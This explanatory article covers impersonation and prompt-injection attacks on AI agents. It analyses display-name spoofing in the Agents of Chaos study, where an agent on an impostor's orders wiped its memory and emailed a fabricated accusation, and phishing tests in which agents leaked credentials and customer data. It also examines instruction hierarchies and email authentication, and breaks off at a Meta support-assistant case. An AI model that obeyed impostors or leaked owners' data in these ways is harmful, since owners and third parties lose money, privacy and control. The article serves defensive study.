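# Identity and impersonation attacks on AI agents

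## How an AI agent learns who is giving it orders

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it send mail, change files or spend money as well as answer questions. Its owner gives it access to resources such as a mailbox, a shared folder or a company account. Its instructions arrive as text, and so does nearly everything else it works on, including web pages, emails, documents and messages from other programs. In an impersonation attack, the attacker tries to direct the agent by posing as a person or system whose instructions it would follow. The attacker may not need a password or a conventional software bug, because a plausible message is sometimes enough.

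A principal, a term from computer security, is a party whose instructions the agent should follow. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how its model Claude should behave, lists the principals as Anthropic, the operators who build products on the model, and the users who talk to it. Whether someone counts as an operator or a user depends on their role in the conversation, not on what kind of entity they are. If a user pastes in an email, its author is not a principal, and Claude should treat any instructions in the email as information.

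Authentication means establishing who sent a message, and authorisation means deciding which of that sender's requests to allow. People confuse the two, but a system can get one right and the other wrong. A bank clerk who carefully checks a customer's passport and then lets him empty his neighbour's account has authenticated him correctly but authorised something he shouldn't have. Provenance is a record of where a piece of text came from, kept outside the text itself. A postmark is provenance, but a signature typed at the bottom of an email is not, because it is part of the text.

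### One request to pay an invoice

Suppose the finance director of a small company writes "Please pay the printing firm's £3,200 invoice" in a work chat channel. An agent reads that channel and can call a payment tool.

The director logged in this morning with a password and perhaps a code from her phone. The messaging platform therefore has decent evidence that whoever opened the session had those credentials, but this is evidence about the account and doesn't show who is using it now. If she has left her laptop open in a café, or if someone has stolen the session, the platform's records look the same.

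The platform then labels her message with an account identifier and a display name, perhaps with a photograph. The platform assigned the identifier and she cannot edit it, but on many platforms she can change the name and photograph whenever she likes. Her colleagues see the name and photograph. A program that receives the message can usually read the identifier as well, if its developer wrote it to do so.

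The agent software, often called a harness, then assembles the text that the model will read. Most of the information about the sender is lost at this step. The developer may have written a check that compares the account identifier with a short list of people who can order payments and discards messages from anyone else. Or the software may copy only the displayed name and the message, or only the message. The model cannot recover anything the software leaves out.

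The harness also gives each stretch of text a role, a label such as system, user, assistant or tool that marks the text's source. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published account of how its models should behave, the application, not the model, always sets the role. The user role covers what end users type, but it is also "a catch-all" for other data given to the model. The label "user" therefore does not prove that a user wrote the text, or identify which user did. OpenAI also concedes that a model running inside someone else's application cannot determine whether there is an end user distinct from the developer.

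Labels can also go wrong later, when a harness rebuilds the model's text. He, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *When Context Gets Root* that a harness may lose the text's original provenance when it hands work to a second agent, resumes a stored goal or runs a scheduled task, and then label material from a tool as the user's.

The model receives the developer's instructions, the director's request, the earlier conversation and the contents of the invoice as one sequence of text. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) calls this "a single continuous stream of tokens", where a token is a word or part of one. Special markers in the stream show where one role stops and another starts. Because of its training, the model tends to treat the text after each marker differently, but it doesn't look up each role's permissions in a table. It also can't check with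 the platform which account sent a message unless the developer has built a tool for that. If the director's name reaches the model at all, it arrives as text in the same stream as the invoice.

Ye and colleagues point out that a manager's request to transfer money is routine, while the same request from a stranger could be catastrophic. The two requests may be worded identically. A bookkeeper in doubt can phone the director or walk down the corridor, but according to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), a model can rely only on what is observable in the current interaction. It mostly has to judge whether a message sounds like the finance director and asks for the sort of thing she usually asks for, and an impostor will have worked to imitate both.

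Finally, the model produces a tool call containing a payee, an account number and an amount. The harness sends it to the payment service with the agent's own credential. The service authenticates the credential, confirms that it covers payments of this size, and pays. None of these checks verifies that the director gave the order. If an intern had changed his displayed name to hers and typed the same sentence, the payment service would have received an identical call.

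### The confused deputy

Security engineers called this kind of failure a "confused deputy" decades before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics on its own use in a file in its system directory, so the operators had given it permission to write there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. One user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for his debugging output. The compiler overwrote the billing records because it had permission to write to that file, even though the user did not.

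Hardy considers the obvious fixes and finds a problem with each. Barring the compiler from writing to the system directory would block users who might have a legitimate reason to write there. Barring it from the billing file by name would leave the directory's other sensitive files unprotected, and someone would have to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared. He concludes that the compiler "runs with authority stemming from two sources", the user who invoked it and the licence it holds, and has no way to keep them apart. A confused deputy is a program that somebody induces to use its legitimate permissions for a person who lacks them.

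Hardy's colleagues first let a program switch between its own authority and the user's, so that it could open a file on the user's authority and fail if the user had none. Programs soon needed more than two authorities to choose from. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are unforgeable references that each identify a file and carry permission to use it. The user would give the program a capability for his own output file, but he could not give it one for the billing file because he would not have one.

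The agent with the payment tool is in the same position as Hardy's compiler. It holds a credential from the company and takes requests from a channel, and its payments don't record whose authority it acted on. The compiler wrote statistics and debugging output in separate steps, but it had no way to specify to the operating system which authority to use for each. The agent is worse off in one respect, because a language model lacks even that internal separation. For this reason, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) describes the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reports the NCSC's warning that the traditional fixes for confused deputies do not carry over to language models.

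ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* gives the agency's reasoning at more length. The NCSC compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into, say, a web form's name field. Programmers can prevent that by sending commands and data to the database separately. Inside a language model there is "only ever 'next token'", so there is nothing to separate, and the NCSC thinks a complete cure may never come. That judgement is about the model and leaves open what the software around it could enforce. Hardy's two remedies were both in the operating system and did not require a smarter compiler.

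### Prompt injection, with and without an impostor

In prompt injection, an attacker places text where an agent will read it, written so that the agent treats it as an instruction. *Agentic AI Security*, a survey of the field by Chhabra, Datta and colleagues (2025), classifies these attacks by who the attacker is. The attacker is the system's user in direct injection, while in indirect injection the attacker owns or supplies third-party material that the agent processes, such as a web page.

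Many injections involve no impersonation. The Record gives the example of a job candidate who hides a line in a CV telling the screening software to approve it. The order appears where the career history should be and isn't attributed to anyone. The printing firm's invoice could carry a similar line directing the payment to a different account.

An attacker can also impersonate someone without hiding anything in a document. For example, an intern posing as the director might write in the channel where the agent takes requests and openly ask for something the director might well want. A filter that looks for commands buried in web pages and attachments will find nothing wrong with this message. Hidden commands and open impersonation therefore need different defenses. An agent could in principle ignore every order it finds in an invoice and lose little, but it would be useless if it ignored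 every order in the channel, so it has to be able to tell whose orders they are.

They also overlap, and the overlap may be growing. For example, the invoice could contain a note that claims to be from the finance director. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), the most effective real-world injections the company has seen increasingly resemble social engineering (manipulating people) more than crude commands to override earlier instructions.

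### The instruction hierarchy

The main defence inside the model goes back to a 2024 paper from OpenAI by Wallace, Xiao and colleagues. *The Instruction Hierarchy* argued that prompt injection and several related attacks worked because models gave a stranger's text the same priority as the developer's. It compared this to an operating system in which every program runs with full privileges. In one example, an email assistant opens a message from "bob" that proposes meeting at ten and then tells the assistant to forward him the entire inbox, which it does.

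The researchers ranked messages by privilege. System messages, which come from the developer, rank highest, followed by user messages, the model's own outputs and, last, tool outputs. They then trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to follow this ranking. For lower-ranked instructions that were consistent with higher-ranked ones, they split a compound request across the levels and trained the model to give the answer it would have given to the whole request. When a lower-ranked instruction conflicted with a higher-ranked one, they trained the model to answer as though it had never seen the lower-ranked one. They assumed that every instruction in web pages and other tool output was illegitimate. Defence against attempts to extract the system message improved by 63%, and resistance to jailbreaks (attempts to get round a model's safety training) rose by over 30%, although the training data contained no jailbreaks.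 The model also became somewhat too ready to refuse harmless requests.

GPT-3.5 Turbo is long out of date, but the ranking stuck. OpenAI has since put a developer level between system and user, and it files tool messages and quoted text under "No Authority", which means the model should ignore instructions there unless a higher-ranked message has delegated authority to them. Anthropic ranks its principals in a similar way but says that the order is not strict. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, state OpenAI's version as a rule. Let $B_0$ be the set of all possible responses, and go down the roles in order: system, developer, user, tool. If $C_i$ is the set of responses that role $i$ would accept, then

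$$B_i = \begin{cases} B_{i-1} \cap C_i & \text{if some response satisfies both} \\ B_{i-1} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

If the system message forbids payments above £5,000 and the user asks for one of £8,000, the agent cannot obey both, so it follows the system message and does not make the payment.

Training a model to follow this rule helps a good deal. Guo and colleagues used such training to raise the average robustness of GPT-5-Mini, a small model, from 84.1% to 94.1% across 16 tests. Against human testers who adapted their attacks, its robustness rose from 63.8% to 88.2%, which still leaves roughly one failure in eight. The trained model also did markedly better on their impersonation test, in which a fake system message gives authority to the attacker.

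The subscript in the rule refers to roles, and no term stands for a person, so two people who write in the same channel both enter as "user", with equal rank. A model that followed the hierarchy perfectly would still pay on the intern's word, because the intern's message did arrive in the user role. The hierarchy assumes that somebody has already attached the right label to the right text, and it has no label that distinguishes one user from another.

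### Four things to forge, and four questions

An attacker who wants that £3,200 can forge any of four things.

- The account or the displayed name. The intern renames himself, or someone takes over the director's real account.
- The apparent role of a text. An email or a web page, which should reach the model as tool output, imitates a message from the user or from the system.
- A position. The sender uses his own account and merely states that he is an administrator, an auditor or the developer. Statements like this are authority claims. Anthropic wants Claude to be suspicious of them even when the name invoked is Anthropic's, and to assume by default that it is not talking with the company.
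- The identity of another agent or tool. In Anthropic's scheme an agent that directs subordinate agents counts as their operator or user, while whatever they send back counts only as information. An impostor therefore gains most by posing as the agent in charge. Chhabra and colleagues list the spoofing of agent identities as a risk in its own right, apart from prompt injection.

Real attacks mix these freely. A stranger can take the director's name and also claim that the auditors need the money moved today. Four questions help to take any such case apart:

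1. What did the attacker forge?
2. What did the system rely on when it accepted the forgery?
3. Which check was missing?
4. What would that check still have let through?

The intern forged a displayed name, and the software relied on that name as it appeared in the text. The missing check would have compared his account identifier with the list of people who may order payments before any text reached the model. That check would have stopped the intern, but it would have passed a thief using the director's stolen session. It would also have passed the director herself if she asked the agent, in good faith, to pay an invoice that the printing firm never sent.

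## A chat user who took the owner's name

The example of an intern who renames himself to get an invoice paid is invented, but *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes how a researcher took over a real AI agent by changing the display name on a chat account.

In the study, twenty AI researchers spent two weeks in February 2026 talking to six agents and trying to break them. The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a language model to chat services, files and tools and keeps it running around the clock. Each agent had a human owner, an email account, access to the chat service Discord, and its own virtual machine, on which it could run any command. Ash, the agent in the main case, belonged to a researcher called Chris and used Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

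An OpenClaw agent keeps its instructions, personality, user profile and long-term memory in text files, all of which it can edit. OpenClaw copies the instructions and user profile into the model's input on every turn. In Ash's case, this text identified Chris as the owner. Shapira and colleagues write that OpenClaw's prompts "declare" who the owner is, and the model has nothing to check this against.

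### One name in two channels

The researcher began under a different name and repeatedly asked Ash for sensitive information about other users. Ash refused and said that such requests should go to Chris. The researcher then changed the account's display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same channel. Discord gives every account a user ID, a number that stays the same when the display name changes. Ash noticed that "Chris" had the same user ID as the earlier requester and refused again.

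The researcher, still using the name Chris, opened a new private channel, where Ash accepted the name. On the impostor's orders, Ash began preparing to shut down its system and wiped the files that held its memory, tool settings, character and records of the people it had dealt with. It also took a new name and accepted new instructions that reassigned administrative access. *Memory Dashboard* (2026), from Bau Lab, the Northeastern University group behind the study, has two copies of the memory file made ten minutes apart during the attack. In the later copy, the agent is called "Amber" and the attacker still controls what the file contains. Ash got its name back only in a separate recovery session.

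The impersonation worked in the new channel because Ash's suspicion existed only as text in the old one. A language model carries nothing from one conversation to the next unless the software supplies it again, and OpenClaw did not supply the first channel's history in the second. It did supply the instruction files, which named Chris as the owner, and the attacker was using that name. The files evidently lacked Chris's user ID, since Shapira and colleagues propose adding it as the remedy.

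In the first channel, Ash had noticed only that the same user ID appeared under two names, which showed that the new Chris was the person it had just turned away. It had not compared the ID with the real Chris's. The private channel had no earlier message to compare with, so the ID could have exposed the impostor only if Ash had known which ID to expect.

An attacker can open as many new conversations as he likes, so a refusal that lasts for only one conversation does little to stop him. A block on the account's ID, stored by the software outside any conversation, would still have applied to the researcher in the private channel. A promise from the agent is less reliable. When Natalie Shapira asked two other agents, Doug and Mira, to move a file, Doug refused and Mira complied. Doug then warned Mira about her, and Mira announced a "lesson learned" and said it would refuse such requests in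 future. Bau Lab's *Agents of Chaos*, a revised online edition of the study, adds that the group could find no lasting entry for this policy in Mira's memory files, so Mira might have had no record of it in a later session. Saving more to memory only partly solves the problem, because an attacker can get false claims saved there too.

After the two weeks, Shapira used the same method to pose as Chris again and told Ash about a fabricated emergency, in which a named man was threatening Chris and all Jews. Ash emailed the accusation to its whole mailing list and to others. It also tried to post the accusation on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, but could not because its account had been suspended for an unrelated reason.

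The study doesn't show how often such an attack would succeed. Shapira and colleagues call it exploratory and say they were not trying to estimate failure rates. Several researchers tried to pass as the owner and failed before one succeeded, and the group didn't document every failed attempt. They also call declared ownership "trivial to spoof", which fits badly with those failures, though it may have been trivial once someone had thought of changing channels.

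### What strangers got without a disguise

The agents carried out many requests from people who weren't impersonating anyone. Shapira asked Doug and Mira, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and belonged to a researcher named Andy, to run commands, list directories, and create and transfer files. They did most of this without involving Andy. When another researcher, Aditya Ratan Jannali, asked Doug to arrange a meeting with Andy, Doug treated the request as suspicious and refused, but still disclosed Andy's private email address.

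Ash was no stricter. Jannali accused it of a breach of privacy, told it time was running out, and asked for a table of all the emails since the previous day. Ash sent him 124 records with senders and subject lines, and most of the records had nothing to do with him. When he asked for the contents, it sent the text of nine emails unrelated to him.

Ash refused sensitive information to one stranger and gave it to another. The agents mostly refused requests that looked suspicious and carried out the rest, whoever was asking. This helps explain why the false name was useful. Strangers could get a directory listing without it, but an order to shut down or to change the administrator looks suspicious from anyone except the owner.

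Better identification would not be enough on its own. Even if Ash had known for certain that it was talking to Jannali, it would still have needed a rule that Jannali was not allowed to read Chris's mail.

### The impostor that two agents caught

Doug and Mira did better against Gabriele Sarti, who wrote to them from his own email address and claimed to be Andy. He said an impostor had stolen his credentials and controlled his email and Discord accounts, and asked the agents to ignore the "fake Andy" until he had recovered the accounts. Both agents identified the message as social engineering and refused. Mira pointed to the urgency, the appeal to authority and the request to distrust established contacts. The agents then asked for confirmation on Discord, where Andy replied that he was still himself, and both treated the reply as proof.

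They were right about the email, and they had a decent reason. An account with a history as the owner's is better evidence than an unfamiliar address, particularly as email senders can usually choose the name they display. But the check on Discord was worthless. Let $C$ be the possibility that a thief controlled Andy's Discord account, and let $r$ be the reassuring reply. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(C \mid r)}{P(\text{not } C \mid r)} = \frac{P(r \mid C)}{P(r \mid \text{not } C)} \times \frac{P(C)}{P(\text{not } C)}.$$

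A thief would have sent much the same reply as Andy, so the first fraction on the right is close to 1 and the reply barely changes the odds of a theft. Shapira and colleagues call this "circular verification". One agent praised the other's matching verdict as "good redundancy", but the second verdict added little evidence because both depended on the same Discord account.

Sarti then offered other kinds of proof, including a photograph and answers to personal questions. Doug declined because Sarti would be choosing what counted as proof. Shapira and colleagues think this reasoning is sound but point out that it would also shut out a real owner who had lost his accounts. A better check would have used a channel that neither claimant had chosen, such as a phone number that Andy had registered in advance. Without one, the agents could have held off on anything drastic until a human had resolved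 the dispute. That approach has a drawback too, since anyone with an email address could then stall an agent by reporting a theft.

The original paper states that the agents "cannot reason" about the possibility that the account they were asking was itself stolen. The online edition says that they "did not", which is all one episode can show. The contrast with Ash also doesn't show that Claude is harder to fool than Kimi, because Sarti wrote from a strange email address, whereas the false Chris used the usual chat service and the right name.

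### Checking the number instead of the name

If Ash's instructions had listed Chris's user ID next to his name, as Shapira and colleagues suggest, Ash could have checked the user's ID in the private channel and would probably have refused there too.

The model would still be the one comparing the IDs, though. The software would have to take the sender's ID from Discord's records and put it somewhere that senders can't write, or an impostor could type the owner's number into his message. The model would also have to make the comparison every time, even when somebody argued that there was a good reason for the mismatch. And because an OpenClaw agent can edit its own instructions, an attacker who got past the check once could have the agent replace the owner's number with his own.

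Ordinary code can make the same comparison before it calls the model. It looks for the sender's ID in a list and drops the message if the ID isn't there, so the model never reads the argument for an exception. Ash's case called for comparing two numbers, which a program can do reliably even if Shapira and colleagues are right that the mixing of instructions and data inside a language model makes it "impossible to reliably authenticate instructions".

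OpenClaw has a check of this kind. Its documentation page *Discord access control* describes a list called allowFrom, which sets out who may send the agent direct messages, and similar lists for Discord servers. In version 2026.2.5, from about the time of the study, when an unknown person messaged the agent directly, OpenClaw by default sent them a code that expired after an hour. Somebody running the agent had to approve the code before the conversation could go ahead.

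This didn't stop the false Chris, probably for two reasons. The study needed agents that outsiders could talk to, so a strict list would have defeated its purpose. The private channel's label in Bau Lab's logs also suggests that it was a room on the shared server, where the approval step for direct messages would not apply. Even a strict list of people who may talk to an agent doesn't specify which of them may shut it down.

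An identity check written in code can also fail because it compares the wrong field. NVD's *CVE-2026-53849*, an entry in the US government's database of software flaws, reports that before version 2026.5.7 OpenClaw's allowFrom check relied on Discord display names, which users can change, instead of user IDs. An attacker could rename his account to match an entry on the allowFrom list and get access meant for somebody else. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-53849* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates the flaw 8.6 out of 10 for severity. Corgea's *OpenClaw*, a security company's copy of the advisory, adds that the practical impact depended on how the operator had configured the software. It advises anyone who hasn't installed the fix to list stable user IDs. It also advises against sharing one OpenClaw gateway, the program that receives the messages, between people who don't trust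 each other.

The same fault affected services other than Discord. GitLab's *OpenClaw* (2026) records it in the list for Slack, another GitLab notice of the same date records it for Matrix, and OSV's *Duplicate Advisory* describes it for the messaging app Zalo. A subtler version had appeared in March. According to GitLab's *OpenClaw has a Discord allowFrom slug-collision authorization bypass* (2026), OpenClaw simplified names before comparing them, and two different names could end up the same. A stranger could then match an entry on the list without sharing the name of the person it was meant for.

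The current documentation recommends IDs. Matching by name is off by default, and the setting that turns it back on is called `dangerouslyAllowNameMatching`. OpenClaw's security audit also warns operators who have put names in their lists. Names are tempting because people know their colleagues' names but not their eighteen-digit account numbers.

### The right account in the wrong hands

Even a perfect ID check would have passed every message from Chris's real account, no matter who was typing. In *Phishing the agent*, Kirk and Daly (2026) tested this situation for Okta, which sells identity-management software. They assumed that someone had given an OpenClaw agent full access to a computer, including the passwords stored in Apple's Keychain, and regularly controlled the agent through the chat service Telegram. They also assumed that an attacker had already taken over this person's Telegram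 account. The test therefore shows what an attacker could do after a takeover, but it doesn't measure how hard the takeover would be.

The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The attacker was after an OAuth token, a credential that lets a program use an account without its password. At first the agent was careful to keep the token out of the chat. But the attacker could reset the agent, and after a reset it had no record of having handled the token. It then sent the token over Telegram in response to a request that looked harmless without that context.

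Kirk and Daly found that agents built on Claude often noticed when a request had a malicious undertone and stayed cautious for the rest of the conversation. A reset removes that caution, much as the private channel removed Ash's. Kirk told the technology news site IT Brew (*How Okta exposed open source AI agents' security flaws*) that anyone trying to trick an agent this way has to work "long and slow". Okta, which sells products for managing agents' access, demonstrated attacks but, like Shapira's group, did not report how often they succeed.

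Kirk and Daly mainly recommend limiting what an agent can reach, because it can't leak a secret it doesn't have. For the secrets it does need, the owner could require out-of-band confirmation, meaning approval over a channel the requester didn't choose and doesn't control. That would have stopped the Telegram attacker unless he had taken over the second channel as well.

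## An email from a supposed colleague

The attacker in Kirk and Daly's test first had to take over the owner's Telegram account. Impersonation by email is easier, because anyone who knows an address can write to it under almost any name. An agent that manages a mailbox routinely reads requests from strangers, some of them genuine.

In Varonis' *Phishing for Lobsters* (2026), Itay Yashar describes how the data-security company sent phishing emails to an OpenClaw agent called Pinchy. Varonis gave Pinchy a Gmail inbox full of invented company data, including credentials for Amazon's cloud service AWS, customer lists, conversations between colleagues and everyday clutter. Pinchy consisted of two agents. One read each incoming email and planned a response, and the other carried out the plan with a web browser, a command line and Google's office tools. Varonis used two models, Google's Gemini 3.1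 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

Yashar also compared two sets of written instructions. The generic set covered productivity and didn't mention security. The strict set added instructions to be cautious of phishing and to verify senders' identities before acting on their requests.

### Four emails to Pinchy

In the first scenario, the attacker posed as Dan, the team lead, and wrote from an outside Gmail account. Saying there was a production problem, he asked for access to the staging environment, a copy of the company's system used for testing. Under both sets of instructions, Pinchy searched the mailbox and sent him AWS keys, database connection details and login credentials for the company's machines.

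The second email was more casual. A supposed colleague said they were working on a presentation at home, couldn't get into the customer database and wanted that week's export. Under both sets of instructions, Pinchy sent a file on 247 business customers. It listed their contact details, contract dates and monthly recurring revenue, which totaled about $1.28 million.

Pinchy did better with the third email, which offered a $100 gift card through a link to a phishing page. Under the generic instructions, it opened the page and filled in the form, but with made-up credentials. When the site rejected them, Pinchy recognised the page as phishing and stopped. Under the strict instructions, it blocked the attempt immediately.

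For the fourth, Varonis registered a malicious Google application disguised as a timesheet service and asked Pinchy to connect to it through Google's real OAuth sign-in. Under both sets of instructions, Pinchy found the web address where Google would send the user after sign-in, visited it, judged it suspicious and stopped before granting access. Varonis gave it only partial credit because visiting a malicious page is itself risky.

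Varonis tested sixteen combinations of four scenarios, two models and two sets of instructions, but doesn't report how many times it ran each one or how often the attacks succeeded. It says that the email-safety passage "measurably reduced compromise rates" but doesn't publish the measurements. Both models were susceptible to the supposed colleagues, though GPT-5.4 was more reluctant than Gemini to enter data on outside sites.

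One failure is enough to show that the strict instructions were unreliable. Varonis's broader conclusion, that agents are better than humans at the technical side of phishing and worse at the social side, needs more evidence. It rests on two scenarios of each kind, and Varonis tested no humans. The scenarios also differed in other ways. The first two required only a reply containing data already in the mailbox, while the others required Pinchy to deal with an unfamiliar website.

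### Why the instruction to verify senders failed

According to Varonis, Pinchy leaked the credentials because it put solving the production emergency ahead of checking who had sent the email. Pinchy acknowledged the mistake afterwards in its reasoning trace (the text a model produces while working through a problem). The model could evidently apply the rule to Dan's email in hindsight, but this doesn't establish why it didn't do so before replying.

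*1Password's new benchmark teaches AI agents how not to get scammed* (Meller, 2026) describes a similar case from a test by the password-manager company 1Password. Claude Opus 4.6 followed a link to a fake Microsoft login page, submitted the user's real password, and then pointed out that the address was a lookalike.

Urgency can't be the whole explanation, because the non-urgent request for the customer export also worked. A larger test suggests that urgency may even make agents more suspicious. *AgentPhishing* (Tan, Li and Zhao, 2026) gave agents the sender, subject, text and links of each email and asked them to choose an action, such as reporting it or replying. Six agents caught every phishing email from older public collections. The researchers then had a model write new phishing emails and revised its instructions based on which emails got past each agent. Four of the six agents did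 much worse on the new emails, while Claude Sonnet 5 still caught them all.

The emails that worked tended to present the request as part of a job already under way. In one example, a supposed engineer thanked a colleague for an update on a data migration and then asked for an access token to finish the setup. Tan and colleagues replaced this approach with appeals to authority and urgency. GPT-5.4, one of Pinchy's two models, had caught 25% of the original emails and complied with 17%, but it caught all of the new ones and complied with none. Gemini 3.5 Flash went from catching 67% to catching all of them. The percentages fit batches of about a dozen phishing emails, so Gemini's improvement could be luck, but GPT-5.4's probably isn't.

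Dan's email may therefore have worked despite its urgency. Like the request for the customer export, it asked for something colleagues routinely ask each other for. The comparison is loose, since Tan and colleagues' agents had "report" on a list of possible actions, while Pinchy had a mailbox full of credentials to search.

The strict instructions were also weak because, as Yashar summarises them, they told Pinchy to verify senders but named no method or standard of proof. A model could accept Dan's name and a plausible story as verification. It could also skip verification, because the software would send the reply either way.

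Better instructions can help a great deal. Meller gave eight models a 1,200-word security guide that listed what to check and when, such as examining a link's domain before opening it. Over three runs of thirty scenarios, critical failures such as leaked passwords fell from 287 to 10. 1Password wrote both the guide and the test, though the guide doesn't mention any of the scenarios. The remaining failures still matter because an attacker can keep sending emails until one works.

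Instructions can also do harm. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (Litvak, 2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, let through under 1% of phishing emails when its instructions cast it as a security-minded assistant, but 97% when they stressed efficiency. A company that writes instructions to make its agent quick and helpful may not realise that they also change how the agent treats strangers.

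### A name in place of an address

An email's "From" line normally contains a display name and an address. Sadek and Kuznetsov (2025) tested in *Your AI Just Got Catphished* whether AI email connectors, which give an assistant access to a mailbox, distinguish between the two. They worked for the security company ActiveFence, now called Alice.

Sadek and Kuznetsov set the display name to that of a company's chief executive, sometimes adding the executive's address to it. The real address belonged to an attacker. The assistants took the display name as the sender's identity, and their summaries presented the message as coming from the executive. Sadek and Kuznetsov write that they got the same result "every time" across multiple models and connectors, but they also mention a few cases in which the model detected the domain in the display name. They got around this by adding text to the email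 that told the model to ignore the headers, which record where a message came from. They don't give the number of tests.

The researchers demonstrated that the summaries could mislead, but they did not demonstrate a theft. They warn that someone who reads only the summary never sees the strange address that might have revealed the fraud. In their hypothetical example, one agent adds a fake request from the chief executive to a finance manager's task list, and another agent then changes a supplier's bank details.

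In these tests, the models could see the sender's address but mostly relied on the name. Even if a model reads the address correctly, the address could be forged, so it also needs to be verified, and the email system has checks for that.

### What SPF, DKIM and DMARC prove

Suppose an attacker opens a free webmail account at freemail.example, sets Dan's name as the display name, and emails Dan's company. The company's mail server can run three checks before any agent sees the message.

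1. SPF (Sender Policy Framework) checks the sending server. The webmail provider publishes a list of servers that may send its mail in the DNS, the internet's public directory of domain names. The company's server looks up the list for the domain in the message's return address, freemail.example, and finds the sending server on it. SPF passes.
2. DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail) checks a signature. The provider signs the message with a private key and publishes the matching public key in the DNS. The company's server uses the public key to confirm that freemail.example signed the message. DKIM passes.
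3. DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance) compares those results with the "From" address. It requires the domain in that address to match a domain that passed SPF or DKIM, either exactly or as part of the same organisation's domain. The "From" address is also at freemail.example, so DMARC passes.

All three results are correct because the message did come from freemail.example, but none of them shows that Dan wrote it. *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* (Herr and Levine, 2026), the current standard, specifies that the checks validate a domain and not the part of an address before the @ sign. It also puts false display names outside its scope. Varonis doesn't report authentication results for Dan's email, but an ordinary message from a Gmail account would pass all three checks.

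DMARC is useful against a different forgery, in which the attacker puts Dan's real company address in the "From" line and sends the message from his own server. SPF and DKIM could still pass for the attacker's domain, but DMARC would fail because that domain doesn't match the company's. This works only if the company has published a DMARC record. Without one, the result is "none". The record states whether the company wants other mail servers to quarantine or reject messages that fail, but Herr and Levine leave the final decision to the receiving server.

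### What the agent's software has to check

The software needs the DMARC result and the full "From" address from the mail system. It should take the DMARC result from its own mail server's record, since a sender can type "DMARC passed" into an email. It should then treat a message as Dan's only if DMARC passed and the address exactly matches the one the company holds for Dan. The stored address serves the same purpose as a permanent account ID on Discord. The false Dan's email would pass DMARC but fail the address match, so the software could label him an outsider before the model read his story about a production problem.

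The agent needs both tests. Without DMARC, an attacker could forge Dan's exact address. If the agent skipped the comparison, a pass would show only that the message came from freemail.example, and anyone with an account there could have sent it. The agent should not treat a result of "none" or an error as a pass.

This procedure has drawbacks. Herr and Levine warn that some legitimate messages fail DMARC, so software that discarded every failure would lose genuine mail. If the real Dan were locked out of his work account and wrote from a private one, the software would treat him as an outsider too. That seems right when he is asking for credentials, but it would be a nuisance if he only wanted to move a meeting.

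Even a pass for the company's own domain doesn't prove that Dan wrote the message. The company's mail server also has to stop an intern from sending mail under Dan's address. Companies often let outside services, such as newsletter providers, send mail for their domain, and Herr and Levine warn that an overly permissive service can produce passes the domain's owner never intended.

### Lookalike domains and hijacked mailboxes

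An attacker can also register a domain that differs from the company's by one character. Because he owns the domain, he can publish his own SPF, DKIM and DMARC records and pass every check. A model that reads the address might miss the different character, but code that compares the address exactly with the one on file would still detect the mismatch.

Litvak found that written rules about domains can even help such an attacker. His best instructions had models compare the sender's domain with the domain of the links in an email. With these instructions, models caught up to 93.7% of phishing emails while blocking 3.8% of legitimate ones. When attackers registered a domain and used it for both the sender and the link, models given the same kind of instructions lost up to half their ability to catch phishing. In nearly all the explanations he analysed from emails that got through, the models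 had treated the matching domains as a sign of legitimacy. They had followed the rule correctly, but the attacker controlled both domains. Litvak recommends giving models outside information, such as how recently the domain was registered.

Checking against a stored address avoids this problem because the attacker doesn't control the company's records. It can't help with a supplier who isn't in those records yet. Somebody has to find out that supplier's real address another way, such as by calling a number that didn't come from the email.

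If an attacker has taken over Dan's real mailbox, the server, signature and address are genuine, so the software has no mismatch to find. *ClawSafety* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of what might happen next. The researchers put malicious requests in emails from senders that OpenClaw agents had reason to trust, and timed them to arrive after more than forty turns of ordinary work. The attacks succeeded in 45% of cases with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 75% with GPT-5.1, with three other models in between.

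Sonnet 4.6 did not forward credentials in any of Wei and colleagues' test cases, although it often leaked other data. So some models can refuse a particularly dangerous request even from a trusted address, but most of the tested models did not do so consistently. To stop the thief in Dan's mailbox more reliably, the company could confirm the request with Dan by phone or bar the agent from emailing credentials to anyone.

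## Meta's support assistant and the Instagram account takeovers

Most of the checks that would have exposed the false Chris or the false Dan rely on comparison with the owner's real account, so they help little if an attacker can get that account by asking for it. In the spring of 2026, attackers took over thousands of Instagram accounts in roughly this way, through an AI-assisted support tool run by Instagram's owner, Meta.

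### From launch to shutdown

Meta first announced the assistant in *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (December 2025), which described a test on Facebook. Meta promised faster account recovery with "simpler verification" and claimed that its systems had become better at recognising people's usual devices and locations.

In March 2026, Meta began releasing the assistant more widely, and it could now carry out some requests itself, including password resets (Meta, 2026). Meta planned to offer these actions on Facebook first and on Instagram later, but it had also started giving the assistant to people who couldn't log in to either service, beginning with "select cases in the US and Canada". Locked-out users are harder to serve safely because, unlike logged-in users, they haven't already given the service some evidence of identity, and a thief can also claim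 to be locked out.

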